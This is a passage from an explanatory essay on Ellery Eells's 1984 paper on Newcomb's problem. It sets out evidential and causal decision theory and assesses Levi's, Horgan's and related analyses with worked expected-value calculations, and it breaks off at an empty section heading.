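# Eells's "Newcomb's Many Solutions" (1984) and the resolutions of Newcomb's problem that it judges

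## Newcomb's problem and what Eells's paper sets out to do

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when unsure of the outcomes. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Two rules of choice that both seem sensible give opposite advice about it, and philosophers have argued ever since over which rule is at fault. "Newcomb's Many Solutions" (1984), by Ellery Eells, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, examines three attempts to resolve the problem. Eells rejects two and accepts a repaired version of the third.

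### The boxes and the two arguments

An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before she chooses, a predictor forecasts her choice and puts the million in the opaque box if it forecasts one-boxing, or leaves the box empty if it forecasts two-boxing. The predictor's record is very good, and the agent knows all of this.

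| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is based on comparing the payoffs in each column of the table. If the opaque box contains the million, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either case, so the agent can choose without knowing which case she is in. This reasoning follows the principle of dominance, which is to choose an act that does better in every possible state of the world.

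However, an agent can rely on dominance only where her act has no influence on which state obtains. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that he will either pass an exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. This is wrong because studying changes his chance of passing. Eells included the no-influence condition in his own statement of the argument, in the introduction to his book *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), where he specified that the agent's act does not affect whether the million is in the box.

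Whether dominance applies also depends on how the columns are labelled. If they are labelled "prediction right" and "prediction wrong", one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act dominates. The answer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that dominance applies to a problem if it applies to any accurate table of it. Taken literally, that would also justify the student in not studying, since his table is accurate too. A two-boxer does better to argue that the original columns are the right ones because they describe something the agent can no longer influence, whereas whether the prediction is right depends partly on what she does now.

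The argument for one box uses the prediction as evidence. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time given either choice, and suppose the agent cares about money in proportion to its amount. Her conditional expected utility for an act is the average value of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that she does the act. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works it out with these figures:

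- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

One-boxing wins by a wide margin. But the predictor must be 90% accurate given each choice, not just overall. If nine people in ten take both boxes, a predictor who forecasts two-boxing for everybody is also right 90% of the time, but the opaque box is always empty and one-boxing is no evidence about what is in it. The argument also works with much less than 90% accuracy. With these payoffs, the two acts have equal expected payoffs at 50.05%. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a 2018 collection of essays, Gallow sets the predictor's accuracy in a similar puzzle at only 60%, which with the boxes above would still give an expected $600,000 for one box against $401,000 for two.

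People disagree about the answer. In *Newcomb's Problem*, another review of the same collection, Spencer recalls that Nozick found his friends and students split almost evenly, with each half thinking the other half silly. Spencer also cites a survey of professional philosophers that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014. About 55% of respondents took a stand, and about 60% of those were two-boxers.

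### Evidence and causes

Evidential decision theory makes conditional expected utility the general measure of a rational choice. Richard Jeffrey set the theory out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). As Jordan Howard Sobel summarises it in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986), an act's desirability is the average of the desirabilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability conditional on the act, and the agent should perform an act with maximum desirability. The conditional probability is a ratio, P(q/p) = P(p & q)/P(p), which does not distinguish causes from signs. For example, when a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads on the next toss becomes more probable, even though the first toss does not cause the second result.

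In *Causal Decision Theory*, Eells (1985) describes evidential deliberation as a search for the act that would be the best evidence that the good outcomes are coming. In causal decision theory, by contrast, the agent explicitly considers the causal relations between her acts and the outcomes. A causal theorist can agree that one-boxing is excellent evidence of a million dollars, but she takes both boxes because her choice can't affect whether the million is already there.

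The same conflict arises without a science-fiction predictor. In medical versions, an underlying factor causes both a disease and an attractive habit that is harmless in itself. Dominance favours indulging in the habit, but conditional expected utility counts against it because indulging is evidence of the disease. In *Decision*, a later chapter on the subject, Jeffrey describes the general difficulty for his theory as one in which the agent sees her acts as "mere symptoms" of conditions that she would promote or prevent if she could.

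### Eells's article

"Newcomb's Many Solutions" is a 47-page paper in the journal *Theory and Decision*. Eells starts with two versions of the problem, which his abstract doesn't describe, and then examines three analyses by other philosophers. Isaac Levi, in *Newcomb's Many Problems* (1975, reprinted in 1978), holds that the usual story leaves the problem underspecified. Terence Horgan argued for taking one box in 1981, using counterfactuals about what the predictor would have done. Henry Kyburg's 1980 analysis concerns acts and the conditional probabilities that go with them. Eells concludes that Levi and Horgan do not offer genuine solutions and that Kyburg's analysis is correct "if appropriately elaborated and modified", so the solution he endorses is partly his own.

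The title is almost certainly a play on Levi's "Newcomb's Many Problems", which had appeared in the same journal nine years earlier and is the earliest of the three articles Eells examines. This is an inference, since the abstract doesn't mention the echo. The title may also be ironic, because Levi's "many problems" fits his complaint that one story can stand for several different decisions, while Eells keeps only one of the three supposed solutions.

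By 1984 Eells already had a position to defend. He had written his doctoral dissertation on Newcomb's problem and conditional expected utility, and then the 1982 book. In Chapters 6 and 7 of the book, he argues that maximising conditional expected utility, properly understood, gives the same prescriptions as dominance and causal decision theory. If so, an evidential theorist can take both boxes without adding causation to her theory. In *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, Brad Armendt (1988) named Eells as the most thorough defender of the view that causal decision theory is superfluous. One of the three analyses might support Eells's position, but the other two threatened it, Levi's by casting doubt on the problem itself and Horgan's by favouring taking only one box.

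The three analyses do not include the causal theories, which is a little surprising given how prominent those theories were by then. Eells had addressed them in Chapter 5 of the book, where he argues that a successful approach through conditional expected utility would have important advantages over the causal one. Despite its title, his article is therefore a poor guide to the whole range of answers available in 1984.

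### What would a genuine solution have to do?

The word "genuine" matters a great deal, but Eells's abstract gives no test for it, so what follows is a reconstruction of what the word could reasonably require.

A solution should at least answer the problem as Nozick posed it, in which the agent has strong evidence that the prediction matches her choice, has no influence over what is in the box, and knows both things. A solution that drops either condition without saying so answers an easier question. Without the correlation there is nothing to solve, because, as Huttegger points out, both theories then favour two boxes, since one-boxing just costs $1,000. If the agent can influence what is in the box, she is in the position of the exam student, for whom dominance was never a good guide.

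It is not always obvious when this has happened. Huw Price and Yang Liu, in an essay that Gallow discusses, hold that an agent in Newcomb's problem should regard her decision to one-box as causing the earlier prediction. Evidential and causal theory would then both recommend one-boxing. James Joyce, writing in the same collection, defines the problem so as to rule out backward causation, so on his definition Price and Liu are discussing a different problem. They would probably disagree, since their claim is about what causation is. Gallow finds that the contributors use the name "Newcomb's problem" inconsistently, and a verdict of "not a genuine solution" is only as well supported as the critic's view of what belongs to the problem.

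A solution should also locate the mistake in the argument it rejects. One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich, when people who take one box almost always go home with $1 million. Two-boxers reply, as Spencer explains, that one must compare people who had the same opportunities, and that a two-boxer always ends up $1,000 ahead of a one-boxer who faced the same boxes. Both observations are true, but the challenge restates the conditional expected utility argument and the reply restates the dominance argument, so neither gives the other side a reason to change its mind.

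Eells's own approach has some trouble meeting the demand that a solution leave the problem unchanged. He argues that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires gets no further evidence about the prediction from her act. If he is right, the 90% figures no longer describe her beliefs when she decides, and the conditional expected utility calculation favours taking both boxes. It is then unclear whether Eells has solved the problem or removed it. Gallow notes that Eells understood the argument as a defence of evidential theory, but José Luis Bermúdez uses closely related reasoning to conclude that realistic cases of this sort are not Newcomb problems.

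Eells also needs the choice and the prediction to have a common cause, something in the agent's make-up that produces the choice and lets the predictor foresee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "noncontentious elaboration" of the story, but *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) argues that examples with common causes are equivalent to a different problem, in which the predictor makes her forecasts come true by interfering with the agent's decision. If that is right, a solution built on a common cause would fail the test that Eells applied to Levi and Horgan. Eells could answer that he keeps every fact in the story and disputes only what the agent should believe once she has examined her own mind. That seems a fair reply, provided that ordinary rational agents can examine their minds so well.

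In Sobel's account, Nozick presented the problem in 1969 as a conflict between dominance and maximising expected utility. Robert Stalnaker, in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and then Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in a 1978 paper, turned it into a conflict between two conceptions of expected utility, one evidential and one causal. A solution then had to establish which kind of expected utility the agent should maximise, rather than when she should trust each principle, and it became incidental that two-boxing dominates. Sobel thinks philosophers widely overlooked this, and would probably never have tried defences like Eells's if they had promptly constructed examples without a dominant act.

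### Sobel's ordering of responses

Two years after Eells's article, Sobel opened his own paper by arranging the responses to Newcomb-like challenges in a rough progression. The first group charges that the challenges are incoherent or irrelevant. The second group, the "stonewalling" evidential theorists, takes one box and sees no difficulty. The third group defends evidential theory by saying that it gets the right answer when an ideal agent applies it properly, which for Newcomb's problem means taking both boxes. The fourth group, the conservative revisers, alters the evidential rule but keeps causation out of it. The last group, the radicals, claims that only causal decision theories get all such cases right.

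Sobel does not mention Levi, Horgan or Kyburg in the paper, so where they fit is partly guesswork. Eells is easy to place because Sobel treats him as the chief representative of the defence that appeals to ideal agents. Kyburg's analysis, in the form Eells gave it, belongs there too, though Kyburg might not have accepted that grouping.

Levi belongs nearest the beginning, though he does not fit well there. Calling a story incomplete is different from calling it incoherent, since one can supply the missing information, and the completed story may be relevant. Levi's later work fits better. In 2000 he objected to any theory in which an agent assigns probabilities to her own acts while she deliberates, and he held that Newcomb's problem itself involves this mistake. That is much closer to a charge of incoherence, but Eells was judging an earlier article.

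Horgan is even harder to place in Sobel's progression. He reached the same conclusion as the stonewallers, but he argued for it instead of simply refusing to be troubled. His argument used counterfactuals, the causal theorists' own tools, to defend the choice that causal theorists reject. The progression has no place for this view because Sobel arranged it by how people respond to an attack on evidential theory and never meant it to sort solutions to Newcomb's problem in general.

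None of the three belongs among the conservative revisers. Sobel's example of a conservative revision is Jeffrey's 1981 proposal that an agent should choose an act that still looks at least as good as the alternatives on the supposition that she has finally decided on it. Jeffrey had given up on this as a full solution by 1983. When Eells talks of "modifying", he means modifying Kyburg's analysis, and his book defends the rule of maximising conditional expected utility as it stands.

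Eells's article does not judge the radical end of the progression, at least not as one of its three named targets. He certainly knew the work, since his reference list includes Gibbard and Harper's paper, Brian Skyrms's book *Causal Necessity* (1980) and Lewis's "Causal Decision Theory" (1981), though nothing by Sobel.

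## Levi: the problem is not fully specified

Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that the predictor's reliability can be read in two ways. On the first reading, whatever a person chooses, the predictor has very probably predicted that choice. On the second, whatever the predictor predicts, the person will very probably do it. Calculating conditional expected utility requires the probability of the prediction given the choice, but the second reading supplies only the probability of the choice given the prediction. To get from one to the other, the agent also needs the unconditional probability of each prediction, which the usual statement of the problem doesn't include.

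Nozick's original description (1969) is of a being that has often predicted people's choices correctly and has never, as far as the agent knows, been wrong about hers, so its next prediction will "almost certainly" be correct. This makes it probable that prediction and choice match, but it states neither conditional probability. Later writers often fill the gap without comment. For example, Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, start from a record of 90% correct predictions and treat it as a 90% chance of a correct prediction given each choice.

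### How the conflict can disappear

Suppose that 90% of the predictor's forecasts come true, whichever forecast it makes. The figures here are an illustration and not Levi's own. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the million is there if the agent takes one box:

P(forecast one | take one) = P(take one | forecast one) × P(forecast one) / P(take one)

If the two forecasts are equally probable beforehand, the probability of the million is 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing. The expected value is then $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, as on the first reading.

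Now suppose that the predictor forecasts one-boxing 99.99% of the time. Out of 100,000 players, the numbers would be as follows.

| | Went on to take one box | Went on to take both |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor forecast one-boxing (99,990 players) | 89,991 | 9,999 |
| Predictor forecast two-boxing (10 players) | 1 | 9 |

Nine forecasts in ten still come true in each row. But 9,999 of the 10,008 people who took both boxes found the million, as did all but one of the people who took one box. One-boxing has an expected payoff of about $999,989, and two-boxing about $1,000,101. Taking both boxes is still slight evidence that the million is missing, but this lowers the expected payoff by only about $888, which is less than the $1,000 in the visible box. Dominance and conditional expected utility therefore both favour taking two boxes.

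On the first reading this can't happen. If the predictor has a 90% chance of having foreseen each choice, one-boxing is worth $900,000 no matter how many people one-box.

Levi is therefore right that the second reading doesn't guarantee a conflict between the two arguments. But with Newcomb's payoffs and 90% accuracy, the conflict disappears only if the prior probability of a one-box forecast is extreme, above about 99.989% or below about 0.011%. The ambiguity matters more when the prizes are closer together. With only $10,000 at stake in the opaque box, a prior of 99% is enough to make both arguments favor two-boxing.

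Levi's theory in "On Indeterminate Probabilities" (1974), which his article on Newcomb's problem cites, covers cases in which an agent has no idea what the prior is. It lets her use a set of probability distributions and rule out any act that isn't best on at least one of them. If several acts remain, she can compare their worst outcomes. On the second reading both acts remain, since one-boxing is best at a prior of 0.5 and two-boxing at 0.9999. The worst outcome of two-boxing is $1,000 and the worst outcome of one-boxing is nothing, so the theory would recommend taking both boxes, without any appeal to causes. This application of the theory to Newcomb's problem is a reconstruction.

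Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, make a related objection to the structure of the problem. They represent the two recommendations as Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how the probabilities of different variables depend on each other, and prove that the two nets are incompatible. In their explanation, which Johnson (2025) quotes in the lecture slides *Newcomb's Paradox*, the one-boxer assumes that the agent sets the probability of her choice but can't affect the probability of the prediction given that choice. The two-boxer assumes that the predictor can't affect the probability of the choice given the prediction. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the two sides are answering different questions and that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant.

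That claim is much bigger than Levi's and harder to accept. A causal theorist can agree with all of the one-boxer's probabilities and still take both boxes, so the two sides can disagree about the same fully specified game.

### The infallible predictor

Levi's ambiguity disappears if the predictor is never wrong, because everyone who takes one box must then have had a one-box forecast, whatever the prior was (as long as both forecasts had some chance of being made). Levi treats this case as a choice under certainty. The agent knows that one-boxing will get her $1,000,000 and two-boxing will get her $1,000, and she is sure that the other two outcomes in the payoff table, $1,001,000 and nothing, will not occur. She should therefore take one box.

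Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, reports a widely held view that one-boxing is the only rational choice when the predictor is known never to err. But a causal theorist can reasonably reply that being certain the prediction matches her choice gives the agent no influence over the prediction, and that if the million is there, she still leaves $1,000 behind by taking one box. It would also be strange if two-boxing were right at 99.9999% accuracy and wrong at 100%, when nothing about the boxes or their history has changed.

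The reply is weaker if the predictor *cannot* err than if it merely never does. If it cannot err, the agent can't take both boxes while the million is there, so the dominance argument favors an outcome that is not available to her. But Levi's argument requires only that she be certain the prediction is correct, so it covers both cases, and a two-boxer can resist it in the case where the predictor could err but never does.

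### The two urns

Levi returned to the subject in *A note on newcombmania* (1982), where he described what he called the "pseudo Newcomb problem". As Johnson quotes it, a demon draws one opaque box at random from each of two urns, well before the agent chooses. In urn 1, 10 of the 100 boxes hold a million dollars and the rest are empty. In urn 2, 90 of the 100 hold a million. The agent can take either the box from urn 1 together with a transparent box holding $1,000, or only the box from urn 2.

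The first option has an expected payoff of $101,000 and the second $900,000, the same as in Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor. Here almost nobody would choose the first option for the extra $1,000, even though the demon has already drawn the boxes and the agent's choice can't change what is in them. The comparison seems to be aimed at people who take both of Newcomb's boxes because the contents are already settled. If that were a good enough reason, it should also justify choosing the first option with the urns.

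That reason isn't good enough, but causal theorists have a better one. In the urn case, the agent's choice determines which of two opaque boxes she gets. If the demon draws from each urn independently, there are four possible states.

| State of the two opaque boxes | Probability | Urn 1 box plus $1,000 | Urn 2 box alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold a million | 9% | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Only the urn 2 box does | 81% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
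| Only the urn 1 box does | 1% | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Neither does | 9% | $1,000 | $0 |

Taking the extra $1,000 is better in three of the states but much worse in the most probable one, so neither act dominates. A causal theorist uses these same probabilities for both acts, because her choice doesn't affect the draw, and she also gets expected values of $900,000 and $101,000. She chooses the urn 2 box because it gives her a 90% chance of a million dollars.

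In Newcomb's problem there is only one opaque box, and the agent gets it either way. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis says two-boxers think they have no choice between taking the million and leaving it. With the urns, the agent often has that choice, since 82% of the time exactly one of the two opaque boxes holds a million.

So the urn example doesn't refute causal reasoning, but it does show that a two-boxer shouldn't rely on the slogan that the money is already there or it isn't, which is equally true in both problems. Levi might answer that each act has the same probabilities and payoffs in both, and that the causal theorist should explain why anything else should matter. That is a fair demand, but it repeats the original dispute. Someone who already doubts that conditional expected utility is the right measure has no reason to treat the two problems alike.

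David Lewis responded in *Levi against u-maximization* (1983), whose title uses his label for maximising causal expected utility. Levi answered in *The wrong box* (1983), which the *Journal of Philosophy* printed directly after Lewis's paper. Eells's reference list includes Levi's 1982 note but neither of these papers.

### Eells's verdict and the missing probabilities

Eells's abstract doesn't give his reasons for denying that Levi's 1975 analysis is a genuine solution, but his other commitments suggest two.

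A person can respond to an incomplete story by completing it. Levi shows that some ways of completing Newcomb's story contain no conflict, but others contain one, and pointing to the harmless versions doesn't show which argument is mistaken in the difficult ones. Levi's treatment of the infallible predictor also ends in one-boxing. Eells defends two-boxing on evidential grounds, so for him that would be the wrong answer in the case that matters most.

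The first reason seems strong enough to support the verdict, but the verdict is a little unfair to Levi if he never thought there was a single problem to solve.

The most obvious way to complete the story is to stipulate the missing probabilities, as the philosopher of statistics Teddy Seidenfeld does. We can add to the story that 90% of one-boxers have found the million, that 90% of two-boxers have found the opaque box empty, and that the agent's own beliefs match these figures. This settles what "reliable" means and guarantees the conflict whatever the prior. Levi's charge of ambiguity then no longer applies to the problem, although it remains a good criticism of anyone who infers those numbers from the predictor's record of success alone.

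A drawback of the stipulation is that it requires the agent's beliefs to match the statistics. She can take her probabilities from a record of what other people found only if she has no better information about herself, and Eells thinks she has some. But someone who objects on these grounds is saying that a rational agent couldn't have the beliefs the story assigns to her, not that the story leaves something out.

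### Is the problem ill-formed?

Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, go much further than Levi. They argue that no added information could help, because nobody can understand the situation.

Maitzen and Wilson start with an agent who sees the two boxes but has no belief that the contents depend on a prediction. She should obviously take both, so this isn't yet Newcomb's problem. She must also believe that the predictor has predicted how many boxes she will take. They then ask in which circumstances she will take them. The answer has to be those in which she believes that the predictor has predicted how many boxes she will take, which contains the same phrase again. They see only one way to stop the regress, which is to let "how many boxes you will take" mean "two boxes". But then the agent believes that the opaque box is empty, and the problem is trivial. If the regress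 doesn't stop, the description is infinitely long, and no one can grasp it.

The regress looks avoidable, because people can identify a predicted event by its time and place. If a friend writes down what you will order at lunch tomorrow and tells you that he has done so, you understand him. At lunch you will believe that he has made a prediction, and this belief may affect your order, but the prediction doesn't have to include a full description of your beliefs. Similarly, "how many boxes you will take at noon" refers to whatever number it turns out to be.

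Maitzen and Wilson also accept some surprising consequences. They think a similar regress makes the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma incomprehensible. In this game, two players choose separately whether to cooperate, and each does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. When an objector compares Newcomb's problem to the idea of a God who foreknows people's actions, they reply that they don't claim to understand that idea either. Anyone who thinks she does understand these things has a reason to doubt the argument.

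Their answer to the stipulated probabilities is more interesting. If a conditional probability is a ratio, then the probability of the million given one-boxing is undefined when one-boxing has probability zero. They argue that a rational agent would give one-boxing zero probability unless she already accepted the figures that make it attractive. But she can accept those figures only if she already gives one-boxing some probability above zero, and so on without end. This shows that the two attitudes depend on each other, but not that she can't have both. An agent can consistently accept the 90% figures while being unsure what she will do. She could also treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios.

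Giving probabilities to one's own acts is still a problem, and Levi came to reject such probabilities altogether. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, he credits Seidenfeld and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with pushing him to this view. It undermines his 1975 distinction. The probability of a choice given a prediction is a probability of the agent's own act, so she couldn't use the second reading while she deliberates. On the ratio definition she couldn't use the first reading either, and Seidenfeld's stipulation would then require conditional probabilities that aren't defined as ratios.

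## Causal decision theories and Horgan's case for one box

Causal decision theories avoid much of the trouble that Levi found in Newcomb's problem. They require only q, the agent's probability that the million is already in the opaque box, and not the probability of the prediction given the choice or of the choice given the prediction. Levi found that the usual story leaves q out, but in these theories two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever q is. Horgan argues for one box by taking the simplest of these theories and changing only how the agent should understand the word "if".

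### Gibbard and Harper's rule

Gibbard and Harper, in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978, reprinted 1981), start from the idea that someone weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she did it. They call a statement of the form "If I were to do A, then C would happen" a counterfactual, even when the agent may go on to do A. The value of an act is then

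U(A) = Σ P(if I did A, O would happen) × V(O)

Here the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, P is the agent's probability, and V is how much she values each outcome. The rule closely resembles Jeffrey's conditional expected utility, but it uses the probability of a counterfactual instead of a conditional probability.

The agent's choice has no effect on what is in the opaque box, so "if I took one box, I would get $1,000,000" and "if I took both boxes, I would get $1,001,000" are each true exactly when the million is there. Both therefore have probability q.

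- One box: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $0 = $1,000,000q
- Both boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = $1,000,000q + $1,000

If q, the probability that the opaque box contains $1,000,000, is 0.9, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $901,000. If q is 0.1, the values are $100,000 and $101,000. With a 90% accurate predictor, the evidential calculation compares $900,000 for one box with $101,000 for two. A causal theorist considers this a mistake, because it values one-boxing as if the opaque box were probably full and two-boxing as if it were probably empty.

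### Skyrms, Lewis and Sobel

Gibbard and Harper's rule works only if there is always a definite fact about what would happen. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose you can pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. You would lose either $99 or $100. But if there is no fact about how the coin would have landed, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false. Each gets probability zero, so the rule values the bet at zero, which is no worse than refusing it.

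Lewis's version of 1981 handles such cases with a different formula:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

Each K is a "dependency hypothesis", a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend on what she does. She can't influence which K is true, so she gives each one the same weight for every act. In one example, the agent can brush Lewis's cat Bruce, stroke him or leave him alone, and Bruce may purr loudly, softly or not at all. That makes 27 hypotheses, including one on which Bruce doesn't purr whatever the agent does. If chance is involved, the hypothesis gives the chance of each outcome. With a fair coin, the bet therefore has an expected loss of $99.50.

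Skyrms used the same formula in 1980 but described the hypotheses differently. Each of his hypotheses is a maximally specific description of the factors that lie outside the agent's influence and causally affect the outcome of her act. He wanted to avoid counterfactuals because he thought them ambiguous. In Newcomb's problem the relevant factor is whether the million is in the box, so there are two hypotheses, with probabilities q and 1 − q. Lewis's and Skyrms's theories therefore give the same figures as Gibbard and Harper's.

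Howard Sobel's version belongs to the same family, although Eells's reference list includes nothing by him. It uses U(A) = Σ P<sub>A</sub>(W) × V(W), where W is a complete possible world and P<sub>A</sub>(W) is the probability the agent thinks W would have if she did A. Armendt considers these four theories very much alike in spirit. He thinks their differences are philosophically significant, but none of them affects Newcomb's problem.

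### Two readings of "if"

Skyrms had reason to worry about ambiguity. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, borrows an example in which Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. It seems that if Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse because he is so angry. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after such a quarrel. If he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is usually generous, would help.

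Lewis thinks either answer can be right, because counterfactuals are vague and their meaning depends on context. On the standard reading, the past stays as it actually was until shortly before the supposed event, so the quarrel still happened and Jim somehow overcame his pride. On a backtracking reading, the past changes to fit the supposition, so there was no quarrel. Lewis thinks people ordinarily use the standard reading and switch to backtracking only in special contexts.

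The same thing happens with Newcomb's boxes. Imagine that you have just taken both boxes from a perfect predictor and gone home with $1,000. Gallow thinks many people can hear a true reading of each of these two claims:

- If you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, so you would have got $1,000,000.
- If you had taken one box, the predictor would still have forecast two-boxing, so you would have got nothing.

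Only the first backtracks. Causal theorists need the second, in which you act out of character after the predictor has finished, much as Jim does when he overcomes his pride.

### Horgan's argument

Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, argued that the backtracking reading is the right one for this decision. On that reading, the agent holds fixed that the prediction is correct and lets the contents of the opaque box vary with her choice. If she is 90% sure the prediction is correct, she is 90% sure she would find the million if she took one box, and 90% sure the opaque box would be empty if she took both. Gibbard and Harper's own rule then gives the same expected values as evidential decision theory, $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both.

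This calculation needs only the probability that the prediction matches the choice, which is roughly what Nozick's description gives. But a high probability of a match can't be enough. If a predictor is right 90% of the time only because he predicts that everyone will take both boxes, holding the probability of a match fixed would still make one-boxing worth $900,000, although every opaque box is empty.

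Horgan has a condition that rules this case out. The agent's knowledge that the prediction is probably correct must be "act-independent", meaning that it doesn't depend on any evidence she has about which act she will perform. When the predictor always forecasts two-boxing, she trusts the forecast only because she thinks she will probably take both boxes. If her knowledge is act-independent, learning which act she will perform shouldn't change her 90% confidence that the prediction is correct. The predictor is then 90% accurate given each choice, and the backtracking rule agrees exactly with conditional expected utility.

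Act-independent knowledge of a match seems possible, even though whether a prediction matches an act depends on what the act is. People often know that two things match without knowing what either is like. For example, you can be confident that a photocopy matches a page you haven't read, because you know how photocopiers work.

This knowledge is also Horgan's reason for backtracking. Before deciding, the agent knows that she will very probably act as predicted, so she can reasonably disregard the two outcomes in which she doesn't, $1,001,000 and nothing. On the standard reading, she has to take them seriously. If she is about to take both boxes, she must say that she would probably get nothing if she took one. Yet if she does take one, she will very probably find a million dollars. It seems odd for her to base her decision on the first claim when she also believes the second.

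### Does the argument assume what it must prove?

A causal theorist can agree with Horgan about what the agent should expect to find. In Lewis's description, one-boxers rely on the indicative conditional "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", and two-boxers rely on the counterfactual that they would be $1,000 poorer if they took only one. Both conditionals can be true, and the two sides disagree about which should guide the choice.

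The agent knows that the prediction is probably correct and that her choice has no influence on the opaque box. When she compares the two acts, she can't hold fixed both the contents of the box and the match between prediction and act, because if the contents stay the same when she switches acts, a correct prediction becomes an incorrect one. Horgan holds the match fixed, while Gibbard and Harper hold the contents fixed. The match is very well supported, but so is the claim that the agent can't affect what is in the box. To conclude that the match matters more, Horgan needs to assume that evidence about the outcome should outweigh lack of influence over it, which is what he set out to prove.

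Lewis's account of context doesn't fill this gap. One of his special contexts is a conversation in which someone offers a backtracking argument and cooperative listeners adopt a reading on which the speaker could be right. This explains why a backtracking sentence can be acceptable, but not why anyone should act on it. When Lewis asks the practical question of whether Jim loses anything through his pride, he returns to the standard reading and answers no, because Jack would refuse to help. If Jim were deciding whether to ask, he would choose very badly if he relied on the backtracking reading.

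Horgan could reply that Jim knows about the quarrel, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't know what is in the box. The difference is real, but relying on it makes the case for backtracking depend on the agent's ignorance. It is hard to see why not knowing a past fact should entitle someone to treat it as varying with her choice.

A story in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this problem. The agent has a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for her. The friend will signal "take both" whether the box contains the million or is empty. The agent knows this in advance, so it seems that she can follow the advice without waiting for the signal, or even if she had no such friend.

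The textbook also asks what an evidential theorist should do if the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the box unless she pays £100,000. She should pay, because in dollars, and with a 90% accurate predictor, she expects $800,000 if she pays and then takes one box. If she refuses, she will see the contents and take both boxes, so she expects only $101,000 if the predictor foresaw this with the same accuracy. Horgan's version of Gibbard and Harper's rule gives the same figures, so he should pay as well. A committed one-boxer may accept this, but it counts heavily against a theory of rational choice that it recommends paying $100,000 to avoid free and relevant information.

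The argument raises a difficulty for Gibbard and Harper, because they stated their rule in terms of what would happen, and people sometimes backtrack when they talk about what would happen. On the standard reading, either "if I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it" or "if I took both, the predictor would have foreseen it" must be false, even if the predictor never makes a mistake. *Two-boxing is irrational* calls this dubious as a claim about English.

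But causal decision theory doesn't depend on English usage. Skyrms stipulated that his counterfactuals hold fixed whatever the agent can't influence. Lewis also explicitly excluded backtracking in his 1981 paper, again using the example of Bruce. Suppose Lewis is sure that stroking the cat doesn't affect its purring, but he strokes it only when he is in a mood that makes it purr by telepathy. "If I stroked Bruce, he would purr" is then true on a backtracking reading, but it gives no information about what stroking does. Horgan's argument therefore shows that Gibbard and Harper needed to specify which counterfactuals they meant, not that causal theorists should take one box.

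John Martin Fischer has claimed that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking counterfactuals and still rely on dominance. Carlson (1998) argues in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* that Fischer's argument fails. At the very least, a two-boxer who accepts these counterfactuals must keep them out of Gibbard and Harper's formula, or she will get Horgan's figures.

### Eells's verdict

Eells judged that Horgan's analysis was not a genuine solution. He gives no reasons in his abstract, but his reference list suggests that he examined the counterfactuals closely. It includes Robert Stalnaker's 1968 theory of conditionals, Lewis's 1973 book on counterfactuals and 1979 paper, and Cindy Stern's 1981 article on Lewis's counterfactual analysis of causation.

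The circularity in Horgan's argument would be a good reason for the verdict. Another possible reason is that, where Horgan's condition holds, the backtracking rule gives the same figures as conditional expected utility, so someone who doubts that evidence is the right guide to choice will have the same doubt about the rule. Eells also thought that evidential theory, properly applied, recommends two boxes, so he would have rejected Horgan's conclusion regardless. These reasons are a reconstruction, but the first is strong enough on its own and doesn't depend on Eells's own solution.

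The verdict is too harsh if it implies that Horgan achieved nothing. He showed that adopting Gibbard and Harper's formula doesn't by itself commit anyone to two-boxing. The agent must also decide which facts to hold fixed, and the formula doesn't determine which ones.

### From stalemate to antinomy

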